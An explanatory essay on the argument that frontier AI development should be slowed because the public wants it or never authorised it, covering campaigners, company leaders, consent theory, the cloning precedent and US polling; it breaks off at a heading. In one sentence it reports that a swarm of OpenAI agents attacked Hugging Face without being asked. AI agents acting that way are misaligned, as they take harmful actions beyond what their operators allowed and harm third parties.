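# The democratic-mandate argument for slowing frontier AI development

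## What does the argument for a democratic mandate to slow AI say?

The democratic-mandate argument for slowing frontier AI is that governments should slow the development of the most capable AI systems because the public wants them to, or because the public never agreed to that development. This is separate from the argument about danger, since a person can think AI very dangerous and want experts to decide what to do about it, or think the danger modest and still want the public to decide.

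Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Their critics worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want to hold the work back usually appeal to precaution, which means restricting an activity because it may cause grave harm, before anyone has proved that it does.

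They do not all want the same restriction. Slowing means a lower pace of development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for this, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Pausing means a temporary halt. Prohibiting means a ban until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wants this for superintelligence. Campaigners do not always use these terms in the same way. PauseAI (2026), an international campaign group, wants a worldwide pause in frontier research until developers have learned to make powerful AI safe, but a halt with a condition and no end date is hard to tell from a prohibition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the institute's call for a prohibition but denied that it was one. In Hardin's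 (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

A mandate is authority to pursue a particular policy, given by a public that knowingly chose it. General unease about AI isn't a mandate because it isn't support for a particular policy. A choice people made without knowing what they were choosing isn't one either. A mandate would give a slowdown legitimacy, which can mean either the right to make a binding decision (normative legitimacy) or people's belief that a decision-maker has that right (perceived legitimacy). A decision-maker can have the first without the second, as when a court has every right to rule on a case but half the country believes it has none. Advocates who say that governments *ought* to follow the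 public need normative legitimacy, while those who hope that a public verdict would help a slowdown survive its opponents need perceived legitimacy.

### The premises

Most advocates state only part of the argument. Put together, the parts run like this:

1. Frontier AI puts everyone at risk, including people who never chose to use it.
2. Risks of that kind need public authorisation.
3. Majorities already say that AI is moving too fast.
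4. People who learned more about the question would still say so.
5. A verdict that the public reaches by deliberating has a legitimacy that lobbying lacks.

So governments should slow development, and people who favour precaution should seek public deliberation.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and the companies accept much of it. Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei's own list of risks includes loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. But he also thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems, and he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make it very small.

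The second premise is moral. Drivers and chemical plants also put strangers at risk, and the public doesn't vote on each of them, so anyone who relies on this premise has to explain why ordinary regulation is not enough for frontier AI.

Premise 3 rests on polls, and a poll majority can be weaker than it looks. Some answers may be non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people with no settled view. Other people may mean what they say but not care much about the issue. Pollsters and political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote.

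Premise 4 is a prediction about considered opinion, the view a person holds after learning the main facts and hearing the opposing arguments, so an ordinary poll cannot settle it. Researchers and governments gauge considered opinion with minipublics, groups of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study an issue and then give a judgement. One kind is the deliberative poll, which measures how opinions change. Organisers survey the group before and after balanced briefing and discussion, and usually compare it with a control group. Another is the citizens' assembly, which meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. Campaigners tend to ask for assemblies because they produce a text that a government can adopt or ignore.

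The last premise is fairly easy to defend because it compares a deliberated verdict with lobbying. It would be much harder to defend if it compared the verdict with the decision of an elected parliament or president. Premises 4 and 5 also don't fully support the first half of the conclusion. If the authority comes from the deliberation, it belongs to whatever the participants decide, which might not be a slowdown.

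### Permission and demand

Two arguments share these premises, and advocates often switch between them. In the permission version, nobody authorised the race to build advanced AI, so development should wait until the public agrees. In the demand version, the public wants a slowdown, or would want one, so governments should slow development.

The permission version requires premises 1 and 2, plus the fact that no public has yet given its authorisation. It does not require a majority against AI. If most people had no opinion, the race would still lack permission, just as a surgeon who never asked the patient lacks consent, whatever the patient would have answered. Premise 5 is needed only to settle how the public should give its answer. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2 and the accompanying choice to treat silence as refusal.

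The demand version depends on premise 3 if the claim is that people want a slowdown now, and on premise 4 if the claim is that they would want one once informed. It doesn't need premise 2, since a public may restrict an activity that never required its permission, as towns do with leaf blowers. Strictly, it doesn't need premise 1 either. Voters might want AI slowed because of data centres or lost jobs, and a government that answers to them would have a reason to act even if the graver risks turned out to be small. Premise 5 matters once organised groups oppose the demand and someone has to explain why the demand should prevail.

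The permission and demand versions support different policies. The permission version points toward a pause or a prohibition more than toward a slower pace, because a slower race would still lack permission. The demand version supports only a slower pace, since that is all people ask for when they tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. If a well-informed public voted to press ahead, someone who holds the permission version would have to accept that the race could now go on with public authorisation, whereas someone who holds the demand version would have lost the argument because the public no longer wanted a slowdown.

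Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, combined the permission and demand versions of the argument in a remark that Hardin quotes. He began with the permission version, saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He then made the demand version, saying that the institute had asked and that people found it "unacceptable". The institute's evidence was a poll of Americans, which doesn't show what humanity as a whole thinks.

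### From public pressure to citizens' assemblies

In 2023 the campaigner Holly Elmore urged people in AI safety, who mostly worked through technical research and quiet contact with companies and officials, to take their case to the public. Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause and valued public support mainly as political pressure, because constituents who write letters, march and answer polls give politicians a counterweight to the industry's lobbyists. This is the demand version with very little deliberation. Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show their products were safe rather than others having to show they were dangerous. This differs from the permission version, though it sounds similar, because experts would judge the proof of safety and could accept it without anybody asking the public.

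The Future of Life Institute made public consent a condition in its own right. Its statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, which it defines a little more loosely than above, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". They included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. On the same day the institute released a poll in which 64% of US adults opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until its safety was established. As the news site Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence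 ban*, that figure joins 30% who said "never" to 34% who said "only once it is confirmed safe". (The institute gives money to Transformer's publisher.)

Under the statement, the prohibition could be lifted only with both scientists' agreement and public buy-in, so the public could keep it in place but could not end it alone. The signatories don't ask for a public vote before the prohibition begins. That makes sense on the permission version of the argument, where the burden lies on those who want to build, but less sense if the prohibition itself is supposed to have a mandate. The one-sentence text also doesn't define "strong" buy-in or specify which public has to agree, or whether it would do so through polls, a referendum, an election or an assembly.

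Pull the Plug, a British group, has a definite answer to the last of these. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. In its *About Us*, the group asks the UK government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, which it describes as "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts", and to carry out whatever they decide. Extinction Rebellion had made a similar demand. Pull the Plug says it is not anti-AI. It objects to who makes the decisions, and it threatens to set up an assembly itself if the government "prefers to listen to industrial lobbyists". Its position is premise 5 almost word for word, with the added demand that the assemblies' decisions be binding.

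On 28 February 2026, Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together through London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The crowd peaked at about 300, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!' A nascent AI protest coalition*, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. This was very small for a London protest, though organisers called it the largest march yet on AI alone. The marchers' reasons varied. Illustrators feared for their work, others talked about the water that data centres use, and one man with a degree in computational intelligence mentioned human extinction. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group says the march succeeded in bringing together people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with catastrophe, two camps that had long been at odds.

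However, PauseAI demanded an outcome, whereas Pull the Plug demanded a procedure, the binding assemblies. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly, as a first step to binding international rules. The coalition asked the government for both the assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, in a statement that MLex summarised in *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A government that promises to carry out whatever an assembly decides cannot also promise a pause, unless research should stop while the public makes up its mind (the permission version) or the assembly would choose a pause anyway (premise 4).

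### The debate in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the biggest AI companies took up part of what the campaigners wanted. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that morning and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on the rate of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree among themselves, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

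The others endorsed slowing within hours, in posts quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying that the direction was correct but the details "need working through". According to PauseAI, Hassabis had earlier said he would support a pause in principle. Amodei rejects a pause outright, and in a November essay he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The same essay outlines legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

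Amodei's case for slowing rests on premise 1, not on a mandate, and would hold even if the public had no view. Amodei does write that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that a slower pace would leave more time for "the necessary public deliberations". But the campaigners want deliberation to come first, in order to authorise a slowdown.

President Trump objected at once. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) sets out two more ordinary objections behind these posts, that a slowdown would squander America's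 lead over China and that chief executives who ask for rules that could cripple their own companies invite suspicion. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they waited for the government, he wrote, people would know they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself.

Trump's opposition is especially awkward for the demand version because he was elected, and his supporters can say that American voters have already chosen who decides about AI. Mandate theorists disagree about whether voters also chose his AI policy by electing him.

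On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu describes it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

By then the argument had shifted from whether to slow down to who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but finds that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead in the race. Karpf points out that supervisors can do their job inside banks because the government puts them there and can fine the bank. This is an argument for state regulation, which needs no special verdict from the public. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for Congress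 to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore came closest to the mandate argument. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

Pull the Plug itself has started to use the word "mandate". It called another march through London for 5 December 2026, and in *Let People Control AI* it invited the marchers to a meeting afterwards on the "democratic people's mandate" it sees in the results of the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

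## Does building frontier AI need the public's permission?

The permission version of the argument depends on the moral premise that risks like those of frontier AI need public authorisation. Lazar and Pascal gave an early defence of this premise in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on domestic policy in Joe Biden's White House. They asked whether democracies should let anyone try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a computer system able to do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. AGI in this sense is less capable than superintelligence, but their reasoning applies to both.

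### The case for asking first

Lazar and Pascal argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, "at least through our representatives". They say AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that building it is a choice because nothing makes it inevitable. A few people at a few companies are making that choice for everyone, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". Most debate about AI policy concerns guardrails, rules that limit the harm from a technology that companies will build anyway. Lazar and Pascal think the public should first decide whether to let companies build AGI at all, though they don't say it should refuse.

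If elected representatives can give permission on the public's behalf, an ordinary vote in Congress or Parliament would be enough, and the permission version of the argument would require much less than many of its supporters want. If they can't, supporters have to explain why AGI differs from war or taxation, which legislatures decide without a referendum.

The case holds even if developers make AGI perfectly safe and controllable. Such a system would still be better than most people at governing, including writing rules, enforcing them and setting priorities, so clubs, employers and government agencies would be tempted to hand that work over. People might keep the power to overrule the system, but decades of research on automation suggest that they would fail to use it when it mattered. Democracy could then end through a long series of convenient decisions, without a coup or a rogue AI.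 The worry has since spread well beyond philosophy. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that AI leaders were quarrelling over whether humans should willingly step aside.

Lazar (2024) sets out the theory behind this position in *Lecture I*. Anyone who governs other people needs good aims, fair procedures and the authority to govern. AI companies that try to align their systems with human values are working on the aims, but Lazar thinks they neglect the question of who authorised them. However, the lecture is mainly about power over people, such as a social network's power to decide what its users may post, and a company that trains a model isn't yet governing anybody. The theory could still apply if we assume that the model will end up governing people, or if the company is making a decision about something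 that people hold in common. Lazar likens a person who acts alone to secure a collective good to revolutionaries who secede from a state without the support of the territory's residents. Lazar's examples of collective goods include rights over data, but humanity's safety would fit at least as well.

### Inputs and control

If the public did agree to AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want democratic control over how companies build it. They distinguish this from "democratic inputs," which a company collects when, for example, it asks members of the public what a chatbot should refuse to do. The company picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Under democratic control, the public would set the agenda, including on matters that cost the company money, such as where it gets its training data. Lazar and Pascal expect investors to win conflicts with the public over such matters, whatever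 the company's legal structure. They cite OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. They want public oversight of the labs and a well-funded public alternative to them.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's experiments with public input, calling them a promising start that falls short of "robust legitimacy". It proposes that the public help write the constitution, or set of principles, that AI systems must follow. But these principles are still guardrails on a model's behaviour, and a public that wrote all of them would not have decided whether anyone should build the model.

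In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres points out that OpenAI never did so, and calls building superintelligence without people's consent "a form of tyranny".

### Why AI might differ from ordinary products

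Advocates say that ordinary regulation is not enough because the risk from frontier AI is very large, by the developers' own account, and falls on people who didn't choose it. Those people can't avoid it by declining to use the product, as someone who distrusts a diet pill can. A chemical plant also puts its neighbours at risk without their choosing it, but even a terrible accident there leaves survivors, and courts can make the owner compensate them. Governments can let most products onto the market and correct mistakes later because most mistakes are no worse than that.

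Torres offers more everyday comparisons. In one, the head of a fertiliser company announces a compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. In another, the head of McDonald's announces a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers will die. The second comparison is weaker because people can avoid the burgers. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* describes a neighbour, Tom, who says his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the apartment complex. The other residents would be right to call the police even if they suspected he was lying.

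But the police would stop Tom's experiments without a referendum. If frontier AI put people at risk of death and offered them nothing in return, it would call for an ordinary ban, and public permission would be irrelevant.

Permission matters because the benefits might also be enormous. The technology critic Tristan Harris says the heads of the top labs believe in "an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance" of extinction, and are willing to take the bet. The complaint is that they may not stake everyone else's lives without asking, even if the odds are good enough to justify staking their own. It doesn't depend on the exact odds, which come from Harris's account of their views.

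Frontier AI is also hard to approve one product at a time. American law forbids private companies to build nuclear weapons. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, why companies should be allowed to build AI if it is as similar to nuclear weapons as Anthropic has suggested. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time. If that is right, the public can't approve AI's safe uses and reject its dangerous ones after release, so somebody has to decide whether to approve the system itself.

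### Consent, authorisation and a world referendum

Requiring literal consent would be too demanding. A surgeon can't operate on a patient just because 60% of the ward agrees, and if everyone had the same right over risks from AI, one person's refusal would stop it everywhere. The same rule would ground every aircraft, since aircraft sometimes crash into people who aren't passengers. Public permission therefore has to mean authorisation, a collective decision that also binds those who disagree, which is a weaker requirement than consent. Lazar accepts the difference, and argues that where a good belongs to a group, authority over it must come from the group's support and not from individuals one by one.

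Some advocates hold that only a worldwide referendum could justify creating superintelligence, and that a global pause should last until the world agrees. They can appeal to a maxim of Roman law that what affects all should be decided by all, though people disagree about who counts as affected.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg, also wants a vote. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, he argues that governments could police earlier industries because the harm from poisons and unsafe factories is fairly easy to measure, whereas nobody can trace how an AI system has nudged someone's opinions. But he admits to having "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". The same voters might reject superintelligence if asked about it outright, but accept it if the question added the condition that scientists agreed it was safe. Whoever chose the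 question would therefore have much of the power that the referendum was meant to give the public, which is the same objection Lazar and Pascal make to inputs.

### What happened with human cloning

Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned reproductive cloning (to produce a baby), therapeutic cloning (to produce embryos for their stem cells), or both. But *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois 2017) shows that international agreement was much harder to reach. France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of therapeutic cloning, while states that hoped for medical benefits wouldn't accept a ban on both. After four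 years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, with 84 states in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, considered a treaty from 2008 to 2011 but dropped the subject without a firm decision.

The United States didn't pass a national ban in those years either. According to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a history of American cloning policy, the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 in 2001 to outlaw the creation of cloned embryos, and passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never acted. Some states passed their own laws, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cloning* found that these differed in what they prohibited.

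So the restraint on human cloning was real but uneven, and it was helped by conditions that advocates of slowing AI can't count on. Langlois notes that both sides of the ethical debate mostly agreed that trying to clone a human would be unethical for now, because of the danger to mother and child. No great power stood to gain much by cloning people first. The line between wanted and unwanted uses was also fairly clear, since it depended on whether an embryo was placed in a womb, yet diplomats still failed to agree on it. Many people who oppose AGI don't object to narrow AI, built for a single task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but a general-purpose model has no equally clear line between wanted and unwanted uses.

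Cloning is also a poor precedent for public permission. Legislators, diplomats and committees of bioethicists made the decisions through their usual procedures. In 2015 UNESCO's committee of independent experts advised that "substantial consensus of the scientific community" on safety should come before any further consideration of new genomic technologies. That resembles the scientific condition in the superintelligence statement, but the experts attached no condition about public buy-in. Cloning supports the claim that elected governments can restrict a technology when they want to, but not the claim that a technology needs a special public decision before anyone may develop it.

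### Precedent, use and elected governments

Critics of the permission version can point out that cloning is an exception. Nobody voted on the printing press, the telegraph, electricity or the internet, and if inventors had needed permission, some of these might have come much later or never. Advocates reply that consulting a whole population was hardly possible before mass communication, and that none of these inventions threatened to wipe out humanity or subject it to another kind of being. When governments did face technologies with the potential for such harm, they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. This reply does limit the demand for permission to a very small class of technologies, but even in that class, governments acted without asking their publics to vote.

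A second objection is that people already consent to AI development by using AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and chatbots are consistently among the most downloaded apps. This is good evidence that people want chatbots, but poor evidence that they consent to the race to build superintelligence. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email has not agreed to that race, and may not know that the company is part of it. Some people use AI only because they fear falling behind colleagues who do.

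Lazar's lecture gives a more general answer. It addresses the claim that people consent to the rule of online platforms because they are free to leave, but most of it also applies to AI. If everyone else will accept a product whatever I do, my own acceptance shows only that I would rather have its small benefits than endure its effects with nothing in return. Staying with a company also gives it no authority unless there is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between bad companies authorises none of them. Even with a fair choice of company, people could only accept or refuse what was offered, with no say over the terms on which they live together. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the way people talk about AGI, draws on the related idea that problems of public interest need "votes and talk" rather than markets. Other people's use of chatbots is also no evidence of consent from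 those who have never opened one and face the same risk.

A more serious objection is that voters choose governments, governments have the authority to regulate AI, and the American government has chosen not to stop its development. When President Trump and the companies signed their "morally binding" accord in September 2026, they left audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that the accord assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, and complains that self-regulation has "become state policy". But state policy under an elected president is a form of public authorisation, and the permission version of the argument depends on there being none.

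One reply is that a government does not approve an activity by leaving it alone. Lazar draws this distinction in the lecture, where a law that does not address something permits it without endorsing it. The reply was stronger before Trump signed. Landemore, writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, instead attributes inaction to fear in both Washington and Beijing that slowing first would give the other an advantage. The two compare this to the stag hunt in game theory. Hunters can bring down a stag if they all hold their positions, but each can also leave to catch a hare. A hunter who expects the others to leave will do the same, even though they would all rather have the stag. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives in a similar bind, urging governments and rivals to impose a restraint that no company could safely adopt alone.

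The stag hunt explains why a government might tolerate a race it dislikes, but it doesn't show that the government had no right to do so. Elected governments often make choices under pressure from foreign rivals, on military spending for instance, and those choices still count as theirs. Advocates who still say that nobody authorised the race can argue that Americans can't authorise it on behalf of everyone else, or that a matter this serious needs more than a president's signature. An act of Congress would meet the second objection, even if Congress voted to continue the race.

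### Masley's two kinds of democracy

Even a public with the right to decide may not have the right to forbid whatever it dislikes. Andy Masley develops this argument in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* by contrasting two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs control over how they are governed, including chances to block decisions, and stops any group from forcing its vision of the good life on the rest. Homogenizing democracy assumes that there is one true set of values, that the majority holds it openly or secretly, and that society should be organised around it.

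Masley's example is a small town that votes on everything anyone wants to build there. The town is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. Most voters believe Islam is a false religion that sends people to hell, so the mosque probably won't get built. The rule that a town should control its own land sounds democratic, but here it lets the majority suppress a minority's religion.

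Masley then asks about a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and a quarter don't care about. The homogenizing view implies that the product should be removed. Masley thinks this is obviously wrong, but he finds the same reasoning among opponents of data centres who say that "no one is asking for these". Millions of people are, in effect, asking for them by using AI. Opponents may think those people are mistaken, but they can't claim to speak for the public while leaving them out of it. Torres does something close to this in writing that the public doesn't like AI and that "We don't want it", since "we" includes the people who use it.

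Masley also doubts that public control of AI would please the people who call for it. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, though Masley allows that some may not know who he was. Chatbots that reflected majority opinion would be more conservative than today's. Google ran into this problem when it set up an external ethics board of nine people, who had no power to block anything. In an interview that Masley quotes, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman recalls that the board fell apart within a week, after protests over the inclusion of the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Democratic control would involve people with far more varied views than the board's members and give them much more power.

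However, Masley makes a large exception for catastrophic risk. The essay opens with the worry that AI could impose "huge (including existential) risks that citizens never signed up for". Masley thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and a right to expect that technology won't fill society with very powerful weapons that anyone can get. Masley also considers the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies a legitimate concern. On these matters, people may demand interventions that Masley would not normally consider for a technology.

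His argument therefore limits the reasons a majority may act on, but still allows quite drastic policies. It hardly affects the permission version, which is about risk. It is a stronger objection to the demand version when the demand comes from a dislike of AI-generated videos or of the people who run AI companies.

It is hard to tell objections based on danger from objections based on dislike. The Catholics in Masley's town could say that they are preventing a catastrophe, since they believe souls are at stake. Masley suspects that claims about harm can serve as a pretext, and thinks many stories about data centres are examples. Lazar describes a standard that would help: governments should justify their actions on grounds that people with different moral outlooks can broadly accept. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases easily meet that standard, while damnation does not. Loss of control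 to superintelligence is more contested, but the people building the technology warn of it themselves, and they have no obvious reason to share their critics' values.

### Does stopping need a mandate too?

The permission version of the argument treats the public's silence as a refusal. In a free society silence usually counts as permission, because people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and anyone who wants to stop them has to give a reason. By that rule, the lack of a public mandate to build AI is not a reason to slow its development.

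The law does reverse the rule for some activities. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, or run a nuclear reactor without a licence. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for much the same default for AGI, with nobody building it until people are far more confident that it is safe. But legislatures reversed the rule for drugs and reactors by passing laws, and someone with the authority would have to reverse it for AI too. These examples, the most familiar ones, also put experts in charge. Drug regulators ask whether a drug is safe and effective, not whether the public wants it.

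If no public has decided either way, neither the race to build frontier AI nor a halt has a mandate. Some people never agreed to the risk, but those who hope AI will find a cure for their illness never agreed to wait either. Advocates of precaution argue for waiting because it keeps the choice open, while a catastrophe would close it. This reasoning favours a pause over a prohibition, and it works only if waiting does keep the choice open. Amodei denies that it does, because an authoritarian state might build the technology in the meantime.

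A halt would need legitimate authority, but that doesn't require a mandate. Elected governments pass most of their laws without one, and few people think those laws illegitimate. A government could pause frontier AI or let development continue on the same basis, so the permission version of the argument doesn't settle which it should do. Lazar and Pascal can fairly demand that somebody answerable to the public make the choice, which they say people are now making "passively, by default". A pause to allow time for that decision could be justified without majority support, but it would need a date for the decision. If a halt is meant to last until the public agrees and nobody has arranged to ask the public, it becomes a prohibition the public didn't choose.

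## Do most people want AI slowed, and how firm is that view?

The demand version of the argument requires a public that wants AI slowed, and American pollsters have found that the public does. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after the heads of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slowdown. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI in the US was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

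This majority existed before the endorsements, so they don't explain it. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% said "too fast," according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share was 49% in a 2023 survey that offered much the same choice.

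CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This position is closer to Amodei's proposal than to PauseAI's.

Some poll questions about the pace of AI measure surprise rather than a wish to slow it down. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults, "Is the pace of AI development moving faster than you expected", and 51% said it was. People who gave that answer may still welcome the faster pace.

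More pollsters ask about regulation than about pace, and majorities for more regulation tend to be slightly larger. In the same Quinnipiac survey, 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April, 75% wanted more regulation and 4% wanted less. In February and March, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). That included 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

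These majorities are only indirect evidence that people want AI slowed, since many kinds of regulation wouldn't slow it. For example, 45% in the Quinnipiac survey wanted the federal government to require political advertisers to disclose AI-generated images or audio, a rule that wouldn't delay new frontier models.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement did include a question about a pause. The consultancy Bryson Gillette, which sets out the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. It weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points.

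Respondents first read a description of "Expert-level AI", which works independently and performs as well as skilled professionals across many tasks. They judged possible benefits and risks as reasons for or against developing it, and did the same for "Superhuman AI". When given a list of policies, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

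Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both policies. If "nearly three-quarters" means 73% and "just under two-thirds" means 65%, the total is 138%. The extra 38% must come from people counted twice, so at least 38% of adults supported both slow development and an immediate pause. The overlap could be as high as 65%, if everyone who backed the pause also backed slow development.

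Many of the 38% may have been consistent. Developers can't work slowly and stop at the same time, but a person could want a halt now, followed by a slow, heavily regulated restart once the technology is safe.

Other pairs are harder to reconcile. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals was the second most popular policy, and regulating it like software was the third. Both ranked above the pause, so on the same assumption each had at least 65% support. Drug companies need approval before they sell a product, whereas software companies mostly release theirs without it and fix faults later. Yet at least 30% of adults (65 + 65 − 100) supported both approaches, and by the same arithmetic at least 30% supported both a pause and regulation like software.

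The contradiction is clearest among respondents who work in AI or machine learning. Of these, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular policy, so it must have had at least 52% support too. This means at least 4% of this small group supported both, and the actual share could be higher.

Most of these answers make sense if people took "support" to mean "prefer to what we have now". Someone who thinks the government is doing almost nothing might welcome drug-style rules, software-style rules and a pause alike. We can therefore use the poll to estimate how many people would accept a pause, but not how many would choose one over the alternatives.

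On a separate question about how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, 64% wanted it either never developed or developed only after proof of safety, which is the figure the institute publicised. About 16% wanted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible. For expert-level AI, 56% wanted to forbid it or wait for safety, and 17% were content to go ahead. These answers are better evidence than the list of policies because respondents couldn't endorse every option. However, few people would refuse to wait until a technology is safe without being told how long the wait might be or what they would miss in the meantime.

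Some respondents also seem to have misread the survey. They were asked whether each of several risks was a good or a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. For the potential extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of American adults hold the second view, and some of them probably meant that extinction would be bad. For each of the other risks, which ranged from loss of control to changes in society's values, between 61% and 66% chose "good reason" and between 22% and 24% chose "bad reason". It is more likely that many respondents were reacting to the list as a whole than that they found all these risks equally weighty.

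### Non-attitudes

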